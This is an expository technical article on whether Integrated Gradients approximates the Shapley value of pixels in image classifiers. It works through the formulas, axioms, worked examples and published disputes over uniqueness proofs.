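# Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value for pixels: whether one approximates the other, and why Integrated Gradients scores poorly on images

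## What Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value compute

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. GoogLeNet, a network from the mid-2010s, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns scores for 1,000 kinds of object. If it gives "reflex camera" a score of 0.99, a user may want to know which pixels produced that score. The attribution problem is to assign each pixel a number, called its attribution, that is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Attributions describe the score for one class on one image, not the classifier's behaviour in general.

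How much a pixel contributed depends on what would have replaced it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore defined attributions relative to a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of information, and for images they used a black one. In one application, they studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. They concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary, which a doctor could check against medical knowledge.

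The method they proposed, Integrated Gradients (IG), is related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among the participants. Researchers and software libraries often treat IG, or a close variant of it, as a fast approximation to the Shapley value with pixels as the participants. We need to define both quantities before we can judge whether IG is in fact close to the Shapley value of the pixels, and why it scores poorly on many tests with images. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's main shortcomings to its limited ability to handle correlations between features.

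### Adding up gradients along a line

Write $f(x)$ for the score of the chosen class on the image $x$, $x'$ for the baseline, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. (A pixel in a colour image has three values. Each receives its own attribution, and users normally add the three together afterwards.) The IG attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

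The expression $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ is a blend of the two images, equal to the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and to the image at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, it is the image at a fraction $\alpha$ of its full brightness, so all pixels brighten together along the path. The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ alone changes slightly from its value in the current blend. The integral averages this rate over the path, and the factor in front is the difference between pixel $i$'s values in the image and the baseline. Their product is a change in score. If a pixel has the same value in both images, its attribution is zero, however the network uses it.

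The attributions add up to a definite total. When $\alpha$ grows by a small amount $d\alpha$, each pixel moves by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$, and the score changes by the sum, over all pixels, of rate times movement. Adding these small changes from one end of the path to the other gives the whole difference in score, and IG merely sorts the terms by pixel. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x'),$$

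a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Where the network scores the baseline near zero, as GoogLeNet does for a black image, the attributions divide up practically the entire score. Completeness is weaker than it looks, though. It holds for every baseline, and it would hold for any other smooth path between the two images, so it guarantees the total without showing that the division among the pixels is a sensible one.

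For a deep network the integral has no closed form, and in practice a sum over $m$ interpolated images replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 50$ and a black baseline, the user makes fifty copies of the image at 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% brightness, computes the gradient at each, averages the fifty gradients, and multiplies the average by the image. A single gradient computation gives the derivatives for all the pixels at once, so the method takes little compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a strongly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, the user needs more steps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature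 Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on the choice of baseline, used 500 points, at which the sum of the attributions was practically equal to $f(x) - f(x')$.

IG uses gradients along a path, rather than a single gradient at the image, because a network's output can flatten out, or saturate, before the input reaches its actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, $x$ alone has raised the output by 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. IG correctly attributes 1 to $x$. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1.

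Real classifiers saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) plotted GoogLeNet's score for the top class as thirty random photographs from ImageNet, its training set, brightened from black. Every curve flattened, most of them by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The scores before conversion to probabilities flattened as well, so the conversion alone does not explain the effect. In the photograph of the reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the high score had not depended on the blacked-out pixels, and the large gradients in the altered image still lay mostly outside the camera. In dim versions of the same photograph, where the score was still climbing, the large gradients fell on the camera itself. Integration was meant to solve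 the saturation problem by including the gradients from this early part of the path in the total.

### Sharing a result among players

In game theory, a game of the relevant kind consists of a finite set $N$ of players and a function $v$ that assigns a number, its worth, to every subset of the players. The empty set has worth zero. With $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

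The bracket is player $i$'s marginal contribution to the set $S$, which is the set's value with $i$ minus its value without $i$. If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the players already there when $i$ enters are exactly the members of $S$. This is because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $n!$ orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

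Suppose pixel 1 alone produces a score of 0.2, pixel 2 alone produces 0.5, and the two together produce 0.9. If pixel 1 is added first, it contributes 0.2 and pixel 2 contributes 0.7. If pixel 2 is added first, it contributes 0.5 and pixel 1 contributes 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives pixel 1 a Shapley value of (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and pixel 2 a Shapley value of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, which add up to the combined score of 0.9.

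The rule owes its standing to a theorem. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists the standard conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of the full set of players.
- Symmetry: players who play identical roles receive equal values.
- Null player: a player who never contributes anything receives zero.
- Additivity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's values in each.

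Exactly one rule satisfies all four. The proof breaks a game into simple pieces, each of which is worth a fixed amount when all the members of some set are present and nothing otherwise. In the example, the pieces are 0.2 when pixel 1 is present, 0.5 when pixel 2 is present, and a bonus of 0.2 when both are. Within a piece, the players outside the set are null players and receive nothing, while those inside are interchangeable and must split the amount equally. By additivity, each player's total is the sum of its shares, so pixel 1 receives 0.2 plus half the bonus and pixel 2 receives 0.5 plus half the bonus, which again gives 0.3 and 0.6.

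The uniqueness does not carry over to images, because the theorem concerns players who are either in or out, whereas a pixel can also be at half brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that when features vary continuously, infinitely many attribution methods satisfy the counterparts of the four axioms. These include IG and the Shapley value with absent pixels set to the baseline.

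### A classifier is not yet a game

The Shapley formula requires $v(S)$, the model's output when only the pixels in $S$ are present, for every set of pixels $S$. But a classifier accepts only complete images. GoogLeNet, for example, can't run on 20,000 of its 50,176 pixels. We therefore need a value function, which is a rule that defines $v(S)$. The Shapley value of a pixel has no definite meaning until we choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi define three that matter here.

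Baseline Shapley gives the absent pixels their values in a fixed baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

If the present pixels are the left half of a dog photograph and the baseline is black, the classifier receives that half next to a black rectangle.

Random-baseline Shapley draws the baseline from a distribution $D$, for instance the training images, and averages the output over the draws:

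$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\, f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

Now the half-dog sits next to half a beach, then half a kitchen, and so on, whether or not the halves fit together.

Conditional Shapley averages over what the data make likely given the pixels that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here the left half of the dog comes with plausible right halves of dogs.

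In each case the worth of the empty set can be nonzero, so the values add up to $f(x)$ minus the output with no pixels present. This output is the baseline's score for Baseline Shapley and the average score over $D$ for the other two.

A model that takes two pixels and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose both pixels are 0 in half of the images in the data and both are 1 in the other half. The image to be explained is (1, 1), and the baseline is black.

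| Value function | Output with no pixels | Pixel 1 only | Pixel 2 only | Both | Value of pixel 1 | Value of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random-baseline Shapley | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional Shapley gives half the credit to a pixel that the model never uses. The arithmetic is correct because knowing pixel 2 is as informative as knowing pixel 1, so pixel 2 is not a null player in this game, even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. Conditional Shapley gave the ignored inputs non-zero values, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user is asking about the model alone or also about the data. In *Local Additive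 Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the random-baseline and conditional value functions agree only when the features are statistically independent.

Conditional Shapley is also hard to estimate. It requires the probability distribution of the rest of an image given any subset of its pixels, but even a few exact pixel values may match no other image in a finite training set. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other example shares even one feature value with the input, all features receive the same attribution, whatever the model.

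Work on images commonly replaces absent pixels with fixed values. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines the worth of a set of pixels as the class's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) when all other pixels are set to a fixed baseline. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) uses baseline values such as zeros or dataset means. Baseline Shapley is also the natural version to compare with IG, because both need only a model, an image and a baseline, not a distribution of data. The most direct reading of "IG approximates the Shapley value" is that the two methods give similar values when they use the same baseline.

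### The price of an exact answer

The exact Shapley formula needs the worth of every set of pixels, and $n$ pixels form $2^n$ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which is about a million sets. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ sets, a number with 3,011 digits.

Averaging over a few random orders instead of all of them gives a result that is correct in expectation, but it still takes many network calls. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order requires a call for each pixel, or 10,000 calls for the small image above. Those calls yield only one marginal contribution per pixel, which depends on the pixels that came before it in that order. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. IG needs only 20 to 300 gradient computations to cover all the pixels.

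SHAP, a standard library for computing Shapley values of model inputs, offers a faster approximation based on expected gradients. It draws a random baseline from a set of background examples and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the results over many draws. The library's documentation describes plain IG values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents expected gradients as an adaptation of IG that approximates SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the average an estimator of the expected Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues were more careful in 2017. They identified IG with the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to infinitely many tiny players, and noted that IG and the ordinary Shapley value can differ.

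Other descriptions of the shortcut attach conditions. According to the documentation of Captum's *GradientShap*, a similar routine in a library for PyTorch models, the approximation assumes that the input features are independent and that their effects add up. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists independence and roughly linear behaviour between the baseline and the input. Photographs fail the independence condition, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Most of GoogLeNet's thirty curves were also not close to linear, with nearly all of their rise in the first fifth of the path.

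## When the two agree exactly and when they differ

One condition in Captum's documentation is that the effects of the features add up. This is sufficient for IG to equal Baseline Shapley but not necessary, because the two also agree when the model multiplies different pixels together. The other condition, that features be independent, is irrelevant here because Baseline Shapley doesn't depend on the data distribution.

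Both methods move the pixels from their baseline values to their image values along one or more paths, and credit each pixel with the changes in score that its own movement causes. IG uses the straight path, on which all pixels move together. Baseline Shapley averages the credits over $n!$ paths, one for each order of arrival in the Shapley formula. On each of these paths, the pixels move one at a time, and each moves all the way to its image value before the next one starts. With two pixels, the IG path is the diagonal of a square and the two Shapley paths run along its edges.

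*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a geometric picture for the function $f = x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the credit of pixel 1 is the area under the path when $x_1$ is on the horizontal axis. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, which has an area of ½ beneath it. The Shapley value averages two paths along the edges of the square. The path that changes pixel 1 first has an area of 0 beneath it, and the path that changes pixel 2 first has an area of 1, so their average is also ½. The methods agree here even though neither Shapley path goes near the middle of the diagonal.

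### Sums and products of pixels

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree on two kinds of function. The simpler kind is the additive model, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ can be nonlinear. The effect of moving pixel $i$ doesn't depend on the other pixels, so every path gives it $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show that any method must give this answer if its attributions add up to the total, respect sums of functions and give zero to unused variables. If the model is linear and the baseline is zero, even cruder methods return exact Shapley values. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) lists two of them: multiplying a single gradient by the input, and blanking out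 one feature at a time.

The other kind is a product of distinct variables, $f(x) = \prod_i x_i$. The derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the product of all the other pixels, and at the point $\alpha$ of the straight path pixel $i$ has the value $(1-\alpha)x'_i + \alpha x_i$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \prod_{i\neq j}\big[(1-\alpha)x'_i + \alpha x_i\big]\,d\alpha .$$

Now multiply out the brackets. Each bracket supplies either its baseline term or its image term. If $S$ is the set of pixels that supply the image term, the result is

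$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \Big[(x_j - x'_j)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\notin S\cup\{j\}}x'_i\Big]\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-|S|}\,d\alpha .$$

The square bracket is exactly the marginal contribution $v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)$ in the Baseline Shapley game. The integral is a standard one, called the Beta integral or Euler integral, and equals

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-|S|}\,d\alpha = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

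which is the Shapley weight. So the two formulas match term by term.

A probability argument explains the integral's value without calculating it. Suppose each pixel arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If pixel $j$ arrives at time $\alpha$, each other pixel has already arrived with probability $\alpha$, so the chance that exactly the pixels in $S$ came earlier is $\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-|S|}$. The integral averages this over $\alpha$, which gives the overall chance that exactly $S$ precedes $j$. Since the random times put the pixels in a uniformly random order, this chance is the Shapley weight.

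Sun and Sundararajan give an example from business accounts in which the baseline is not zero. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values and adding the results gives 130.5, but the actual rise is 86. IG and Baseline Shapley both attribute 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

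Both methods respect sums of functions, so they agree on any sum of functions of one variable and products of distinct variables, such as $x_1^3 + e^{x_2} + 4x_1x_2 - x_1x_2x_3$. Sun and Sundararajan proved that, among well-behaved functions, only those of this form make the methods agree for every choice of starting and end point. Feng and colleagues later thought there were probably many other cases, but the earlier proof had already ruled them out for well-behaved functions. The methods can still agree on other functions at particular points. For example, both split the credit equally between two pixels if the function treats them identically and they have the same value as each other in the image and in the baseline.

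The allowance for products hardly helps image classifiers built from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling (which passes on the largest of a few neighbouring values). The score of such a network, before its conversion to a probability, is piecewise linear, so it cannot contain a product like $x_1x_2$, which is curved wherever both pixels vary. The network therefore belongs to the class only if the effects of its pixels add up, and then it could not recognise a shape, which depends on how pixels compare with their neighbours.

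Feng and colleagues tested how much the two methods differ when a network falls outside the class of functions on which they agree exactly. They generated 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five inputs, trained ReLU networks on them, and compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value at 100 random points. The methods agree exactly on the true function but differed slightly on the trained networks, because the networks had learned it only approximately. The methods differed more on a second function, which had eight inputs and included $x_3x_4^2$, a maximum and an absolute value, though the differences for the trained networks were not much larger than those for the true function. They concluded that the choice between the methods could rest on convenience. That may be reasonable for tables with a handful of columns, but GoogLeNet takes 150,528 input values, and its score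 depends on them in far more complicated ways.

### Dimmed images and masked images

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a formula that puts the Shapley value into nearly the same shape as IG. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use it to estimate Shapley values. Suppose we keep each pixel $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and set it to its baseline value otherwise. The expected score is

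$$\tilde v(p) = \sum_{S\subseteq N} v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i).$$

This function is the multilinear extension of the game. It is defined on the whole cube of probabilities, and at the corners, where every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, it equals the original $v(S)$. Owen's theorem states that

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial p_i}(t,t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The proof uses the fact that $\tilde v$ is linear in each $p_i$, so its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is the expected score with pixel $i$ always kept minus the expected score with pixel $i$ always removed. At the point $(t,\dots,t)$, this is the expected marginal contribution of pixel $i$ when every other pixel is present with probability $t$. Integrating over $t$ gives the same Beta integral as before, and therefore the Shapley weights.

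IG can be written on the same cube. Let $g(p)$ be the model's score when pixel $i$ has moved a fraction $p_i$ of the way from its baseline value to its image value. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial p_i}(t,t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the usual formula comes from the chain rule, because changing $p_i$ changes the pixel by $x_i - x'_i$ times as much. The two integrals run along the same diagonal of the cube, and $g$ and $\tilde v$ have the same values at all its corners, so they differ only in how they interpolate between them.

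With a black baseline and $t = 0.5$, IG evaluates the network on the photograph at half brightness. Baseline Shapley evaluates it on a huge number of copies of the photograph, each with a random half of its pixels at full brightness and the rest black. The average of all these speckled copies is the dimmed photograph. But the average of the network's scores on the speckled copies is generally not its score on the dimmed photograph, and the attributions depend on how these scores change. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures, which may be very unlike the network's training images, could produce artefacts in Shapley attributions. IG avoids the speckled copies, but it never tests what happens when a pixel is removed while others remain.

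IG and baseline Shapley differ on $f = x_1x_2^2$ when both pixels are 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The dimmed image scores $t\cdot t^2 = t^3$. The masked image scores 1 only if both pixels are kept, so its expected score is $t^2$. At $t = 0.5$, the dimmed image scores 0.125 and the masked image averages 0.25. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the multilinear extension is $p_1p_2$, and baseline Shapley gives each pixel ½, as it would for $x_1x_2$. IG gives pixel 1 the integral of $t^2$, which is ⅓, and pixel 2 the remaining ⅔.

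Owen's formula also gives a shorter way to show that the two methods agree on products. As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains, the values at the corners uniquely determine the multilinear extension. If $f$ is a sum of products of distinct variables, then $g$ is multilinear too, so $g$ and $\tilde v$ are the same function and the integrals are equal.

The size of the gap depends on how far apart the two images are. Feng and colleagues worked out both attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting their formulas for pixel 1 gives

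$$\phi_1 - \mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2 .$$

With a black baseline, the gap is ⅙, half of the IG attribution. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the gap falls to about 0.02, while the IG attribution falls only from 0.33 to 0.29. At least in this example, a baseline closer to the image brings the two methods closer together.

### Cutting each pixel into small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how IG extends the Shapley value, using a construction that Sun and Sundararajan had sketched in 2011. The construction divides the change in each pixel into $m$ equal steps, treats every step as a separate player, and computes each step's Shapley value in this larger game. A pixel's attribution is the sum of its steps' values. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary Baseline Shapley. With larger $m$, a random order of arrival mixes the steps of different pixels, so the path from baseline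 to image zigzags through a grid inside the cube. In a long random sequence all pixels advance at roughly the same pace, so the paths concentrate around the diagonal as $m$ grows, and if $f$ is smooth the attributions approach those of IG.

For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) the whole transition can be calculated. Consider one step of pixel 1, which raises $x_1$ by $1/m$. If $k$ of the $m$ steps of pixel 2 have come before it, then $x_2 = k/m$ and the step adds $\frac{1}{m}\big(\frac{k}{m}\big)^2$ to the score. The steps of pixel 2 leave $m+1$ gaps into which the step of pixel 1 can fall (before all of them, between two of them, or after all of them), and these are equally likely. So $k$ takes each value from 0 to $m$ with equal probability, and the average of $k^2$ is $m(2m+1)/6$. Pixel 1 has $m$ steps in all, which gives it

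$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\frac{m(2m+1)}{6} = \frac{2m+1}{6m}.$$

The share is ½ for $m=1$, 5/12 for $m=2$ and 0.35 for $m=10$, and it approaches the IG value of ⅓ as $m$ grows. The difference from the IG value is $1/(6m)$, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

The argument shows that IG is the Shapley value of a different game, in which a pixel can arrive a little at a time. It does not show that IG is close to the Shapley value of the game with whole pixels, and in the example the two remain ½ and ⅓ however finely we slice the pixels. We also can't infer from slicing what happens in an image with more pixels. Aumann and Shapley's theory does have a limit of that sort, in which the players themselves become ever smaller, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) sets it out.

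### Four functions on which they disagree

Each function in the following table takes two pixels as input, with values 5 and 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Every function's score at the baseline is 0. The middle columns give the score with only pixel 1 present, with only pixel 2 present, and with both, which is enough to compute Baseline Shapley.

| Function | Pixel 1 only | Pixel 2 only | Both | IG | Baseline Shapley |
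|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | 125 | 1 | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 and 0 | 4.5 and 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-5)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The cube of the sum comes from Sundararajan and Najmi. Pixel 1 adds 125 if it arrives first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170. On the IG path, the sum is $6\alpha$ and the derivative for either pixel is $3(6\alpha)^2$, which averages 36. Multiplying by the pixel values, 5 and 1, gives IG attributions of 180 and 36.

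*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a rule that explains the extra 10 for pixel 1. With a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley splits a product of pixel powers equally among the pixels involved, while IG splits it in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, IG gives pixel 1 a hundred times as much as pixel 2. The cube expands into $x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3$, and the terms are worth 125, 75, 15 and 1. Baseline Shapley splits the two mixed terms equally, so pixel 1 gets 125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170. IG gives pixel 1 all of the 125, two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 125 + 50 + 5 = 180.

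The two methods differ more sharply when the score is the minimum of the two pixels. Along the straight path, pixel 2 is always the smaller one, so a small change in pixel 1 has no effect and IG gives pixel 2 all the credit. In the Baseline Shapley game, adding either pixel alone leaves the score at 0, because the other pixel is still 0. Whichever pixel is added second raises the score by 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each pixel ½. Either answer is defensible, since pixel 2 limits the score but the score also needs pixel 1. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed the same function in 2017, with the values 1 and 3, and called a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

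Remark 4.5 of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different Baseline Shapley values, 2.5 and −1.5, for the minimum at (5, 1), and attributes the signs to $x_1$ raising the minimum and $x_2$ lowering it. Those values follow only if we drop an absent variable from the minimum instead of setting it to 0. The minimum of 5 alone is then 5 and the minimum of 1 alone is 1, so $x_1$ adds 5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, while $x_2$ adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 4 if it comes second. Under the paper's definition of Baseline Shapley, both values are 0.5, which agrees with the 2017 paper.

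A single neuron with a threshold computes the ReLU in the last row of the table. The ReLU has the same scores at the corners as the minimum, so Baseline Shapley gives both functions the same attributions. IG gives them different attributions because it depends on the gradients between the corners. On the straight path, the neuron outputs zero until $\alpha = 5/6$, after which both pixels have a gradient of 1 and receive credit in proportion to their brightness.

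### Proportionality against monotonicity

Since both methods satisfy the counterparts of the classical axioms, Sundararajan and Najmi looked for further axioms to tell them apart. One of these, affine scale invariance, says that attributions should not depend on the units or the zero point of a variable, so that it makes no difference whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Both methods satisfy this as well. What separates them is the choice of one last axiom:

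- Proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the input values.
- Demand monotonicity: if the score never falls when an input rises, then raising that input never lowers its attribution.

According to Sundararajan and Najmi, IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom (the null-player condition for variables), symmetry and affine scale invariance. Among methods that satisfy these axioms, IG is the only one that also satisfies proportionality, and Baseline Shapley is the only one that also satisfies demand monotonicity.

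In the examples above, each method breaks the other's axiom. The cube depends only on the sum of the pixels, whose values are in the ratio 5:1. IG's attributions, 180 and 36, are in that ratio, but Baseline Shapley's, 170 and 46, are not. IG breaks demand monotonicity on the minimum, which never falls when $x_1$ rises. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the IG attribution of pixel 1 from 0.9 to 0, because pixel 2 becomes the smaller one. The Baseline Shapley value of pixel 1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

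Because of this sudden drop, an invisible change to an image could move all the credit from one pixel to a neighbour of nearly the same brightness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that IG may jump like this in networks with ReLU or max functions, but can't if the model's gradient changes gradually. At an exact tie, IG may be undefined. The partial derivatives of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ don't exist where the two inputs are equal, and the inputs are equal at every point of the path from a black baseline to the image (1, 1).

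The proportionality axiom comes from the theory of cost sharing, which studies how participants should divide the cost of a joint project. If several people put money into one fund, it is natural to pay them in proportion to what they put in, because one dollar is like another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible there than in machine learning. An image classifier's score practically never depends on the sum of the pixels alone. Sundararajan and Najmi's best argument for the axiom is that, together with the other axioms, it forces a smooth transition from the baseline to the image, and so avoids the mixtures of black and original pixels that Baseline Shapley relies on.

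### The dispute over uniqueness

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made a stronger claim for IG, in two steps that both turned out to have gaps. First, they stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions). Second, they stated that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The claim did not rule out Baseline Shapley, because it concerned single paths. They noted that the Shapley method, as an average over many paths, satisfies all the same axioms.

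The first step used a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that its assumptions do not fit neural networks. In Friedman's setting, costs are smooth functions that start from zero, a cost never falls when someone's demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's score may fall when a pixel brightens, ReLU puts kinks in the score, and attributions may be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back. For example, suppose the score is $x_1x_2$ and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) brightens pixel 1, brightens pixel 2, darkens pixel 1, darkens pixel 2, and then brightens both again in the same order. Pixel 2 raises the score by 1 twice and pixel 1 lowers it by 1 once, so the attributions are −1 for pixel 1 and 2 for pixel 2. These sum to the total change in the score, and the method also satisfies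 the other three axioms. But no average of paths that only move forward could give pixel 1 a negative attribution here, because brightening it never lowers the score.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such methods by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if the score never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their image values, no pixel may receive a negative attribution. Friedman's result then carries over, so every method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity is a weighted average of attributions along paths on which no pixel reverses direction. This holds for smooth models and, under some technical conditions, for ReLU networks. IG puts all the weight on the straight path from baseline to image, while Baseline Shapley spreads it over the paths that change one pixel at a time.

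Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry constrains the path only when two interchangeable pixels have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline, so they construct a family of paths that are straight in those cases and curved in all others. These paths preserve symmetry just as IG does, but Lerma and Lucas call the construction artificial and see no reason to use it in practice. They also repair the proof of completeness. The 2017 version required only that the function be continuous and have a derivative almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its gradient gives 0 instead of 1. Completeness holds if the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, as is true of common networks, and the derivative exists almost everywhere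 on the path itself.

The later claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, based on proportionality, had a related flaw. They rewrote any attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems so they could use results about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues object that those results assume a method gives non-negative shares in both problems, which the axioms don't require.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give four separate sets of conditions and prove that IG is the only attribution method that satisfies any of them. Baseline Shapley violates a specific condition in each set.

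| Conditions that only IG satisfies | Where Baseline Shapley fails |
|---|---|
| Uses a single path that never turns back; symmetry; affine scale invariance | It averages over $n!$ paths |
| Linearity; completeness; affine scale invariance; non-decreasing positivity; proportionality | It divides the cube of the sum 170 to 46 instead of 5 to 1 |
| Linearity; completeness; dummy; symmetric monotonicity | Per unit of brightness, it gives the pixels in the cube 34 and 46, although their gradients are always equal |
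| Splits products of powers by exponent; carries this over to functions that such products approximate | It splits products of powers equally |

In the first set, affine scale invariance rules out the bent paths of Lerma and Lucas because it requires the path to keep the same shape for every image and baseline. In the third set, symmetric monotonicity means that if one pixel's gradient is never larger than another's, the first pixel cannot receive more attribution per unit of change than the second. The third set as listed applies to smooth models. Extending it to ReLU networks requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a version of monotonicity that allows for kinks. The fourth set covers only smooth models.

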